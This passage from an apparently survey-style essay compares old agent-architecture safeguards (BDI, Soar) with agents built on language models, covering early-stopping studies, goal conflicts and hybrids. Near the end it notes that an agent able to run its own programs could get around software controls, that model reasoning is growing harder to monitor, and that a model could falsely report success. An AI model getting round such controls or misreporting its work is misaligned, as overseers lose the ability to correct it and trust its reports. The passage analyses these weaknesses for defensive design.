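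The software could ask the model to list its reasons for the booking, then cancel the booking if any reason changes. That would take little effort, but the model might leave out a fact it had used. The Procedural Reasoning System had the same weakness when a programmer's list of conditions was incomplete. A test of either method should count the good subtasks it cancels by mistake as well as the outdated ones it misses.

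### Commitment and when to stop

Some current research systems also implement part of the commitment mechanism that BDI agents used. In Fan and Lan's account, Cognitive Control Architecture stores what an agent is supposed to do as a graph and intervenes when the agent's actions depart from it, but it is specific to security. Devil's Advocate has an agent reconsider and backtrack, but does not keep a lasting record of the agent's intention. Neither has general rules for when to continue, suspend or drop a goal.

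Researchers have tested one such rule in detail, that an agent should stop when the task appears to be done. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined about 6,000 runs in which eight open models repaired real software. They replayed the recorded commands and ran hidden tests on the code at intermediate points to work out what an agent would have submitted, and at what cost, if it had stopped earlier.

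Agents did a lot of work after their own tests had passed. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran another 18 commands on average. This extra work accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs in mini-SWE-agent, a simple program, and 66% in SWE-agent, a more elaborate one. In 80–87% of cases in mini-SWE-agent, the model then submitted the same code it had when its tests passed.

Yang and colleagues' rule stops an agent when its tests pass twice with no change to the code in between. On 386 new runs, this cut the cost by 23% and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. The result did not rule out a loss of 2 points or more, the margin they had set in advance.

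They calculate the change in the share of tasks solved, Δ*Q*, as

Δ*Q* = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

where *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code later, and *δ* is the net share of those changes that would have turned a failure into a success. Suppose the rule stops 80% of runs and *δ* is 0.1. If agents would have changed their code in 10% of the stopped runs, the loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, or 0.8 points. If they would have changed it in 40%, the loss is 3.2 points.

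The real agents showed the same pattern. Stopping early lowered performance by 2.8 points in SWE-agent, where the agent would have changed its code in 40% of stopped runs, but by only 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent, where it would have done so in 10%. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stopping early helped because later changes broke more code than they repaired. The old finding that no single reconsideration policy is best everywhere seems to hold for these agents too.

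Neither prompting the agents to stop nor asking them whether to stop worked well. Training them on runs that ended at the right point did change their behaviour. Over six repetitions, the trained agents saved 30% and their success rate was 1.2 points lower, although this loss is uncertain too.

*EET* tests a method that uses experience from earlier tasks to end work early. All three coding agents in the test used GPT-5-mini.

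| Coding agent | Tasks solved without early stopping | Tasks solved with it | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 33.2% | 41.0% | −55% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 55.6% | 56.6% | −19% |
| Trae Agent | 66.2% | 66.2% | −28% |

These are the clearest measured gains for any of the safeguards. They come from software repair, where an agent can run tests to see whether its work succeeded. An agent that writes a market report has no comparable test, so a similar rule would have to rely on a weaker signal, such as another model's opinion.

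### Conflicts between goals

A BDI agent has a library of plans, but a language-model agent often writes its plan as it goes, so there may be no plan to check for conflicts before it acts. A graph like GraSP's could help, since a program can compare the stated effects of one step with the preconditions of another. But GraSP uses its graph to check and repair the steps of a task, and the BDI mechanisms that Fan and Lan found in current systems keep and revise plans rather than compare goals. Soar's researchers are still working out what such a safeguard would need, including in a 2026 paper by Jones, Wray and Laird on the requirements for resolving conflicts between an agent's constraints while it operates.

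Software can prevent some conflicts between sub-agents without information about their plans. For example, it can lock a file while one sub-agent tests it so that no others change it, much as Remote Agent locked the condition "camera on". The lock would not help if two sub-agents wrote incompatible code in different files.

### Joining a language model to Soar or a BDI system

Researchers can keep the old architecture and use a language model for what it lacked, instead of adding old safeguards to new agents. Sumers and colleagues blame the declining popularity of cognitive architectures partly on the many rules people had to write for them. A language model can write these rules quickly.

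In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) had a language model write general production rules for simulated kitchen tasks, such as rules for finding an object. A cognitive architecture then matched these rules to the particular kitchen. Because the agent could reuse the rules in new kitchens, it needed significantly fewer tokens there than an agent that queried the model for every action.

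The online survey *Cognitive Architectures* reports that Yuan and colleagues used one process to generate Soar rules from ordinary language and another to criticise them. More than 86% succeeded on benchmark tasks. The remaining faulty rules could cause repeated errors in a long-running agent, since Soar applies a rule whenever its conditions match, but a programmer can at least find a faulty rule and delete it.

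BDI systems can use a language model in a more limited role. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) built a conversational agent for training child-helpline workers. BDI rules controlled the conversation's structure, while a language model interpreted the trainees' messages and helped write the replies. This made the agent more believable and improved trainees' attitudes towards it. There was weaker evidence that it made them more engaged. They recommend adding a language model to the BDI rules rather than replacing the rules with one, because a model's biases could distort the beliefs and desires the agent is meant to simulate.

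Other hybrids rely more on the language model. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes a design that stores beliefs as ordinary sentences and keeps a library of plans in a restricted form of English. A language model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply that a plan applies. This is more flexible than exact matching, but the agent can choose a plan that doesn't apply if the model misreads a sentence.

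The reported gains from these hybrids are lower token use, successful rule-writing and more believable conversation. These results do not show that the hybrids loop less or drop outdated goals sooner than ordinary agents. To test this directly, researchers could give the same long task to a hybrid and to an ordinary agent with the same model, and change the task partway through.

### Stated goals and actual behaviour

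The main objection to reusing the old safeguards is that they acted on goals the software could read. Soar kept its subgoals in working memory, and programmers wrote most of its operators by hand. A language model's behaviour also depends on parameters that, as Sumers and colleagues point out, nobody can read as rules. So the software can check that a goal is still on the agent's list, but not that the model is pursuing it.

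*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta, 2026) studies a kind of commitment that no written list contains. An agent may settle early on one interpretation of its task and follow it for the rest of the run, even when later evidence should change that interpretation. To detect this, Mehta runs the same task several times and compares the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, at the same step of each run. If the states are very similar, the model may already have settled. This evidence is indirect, because similar text in the runs could also make the states similar. Early agreement can also be harmless if the interpretation is correct.

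Developers can read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but that reasoning is becoming less informative, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's account of its tests. Another weakness, as Fan and Lan observe, is that the meaning of a plan stored in ordinary language depends on how the model interprets it when it next reads it.

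It is easy to exaggerate how much agents built on language models differ from Soar. A simulated pilot with readable goals still kept an outdated plan. The old safeguards worked because the architecture acted on its records automatically, and software around a language model can do that too.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting the model suggest beliefs and draft plans while the surrounding software selects which to adopt, monitors them and revises them by explicit rules. If a company asked an agent to publish a new price list and then cancelled the request, the software could mark the goal as cancelled, close any sub-agents working on it and reject later commands to publish the list, whether or not the model had registered the cancellation.

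This guarantee covers only the actions the software controls. If the agent can write and run its own programs, it may find another way to publish the list. The software also cannot ensure that the model understood the request, or that it works equally hard on every goal it accepts. Many of the software's rules depend on whether a goal is achieved or impossible. If the model supplies that information, a false report of success will end the goal. A separate test can catch some false reports, but only for goals that somebody knows how to test.
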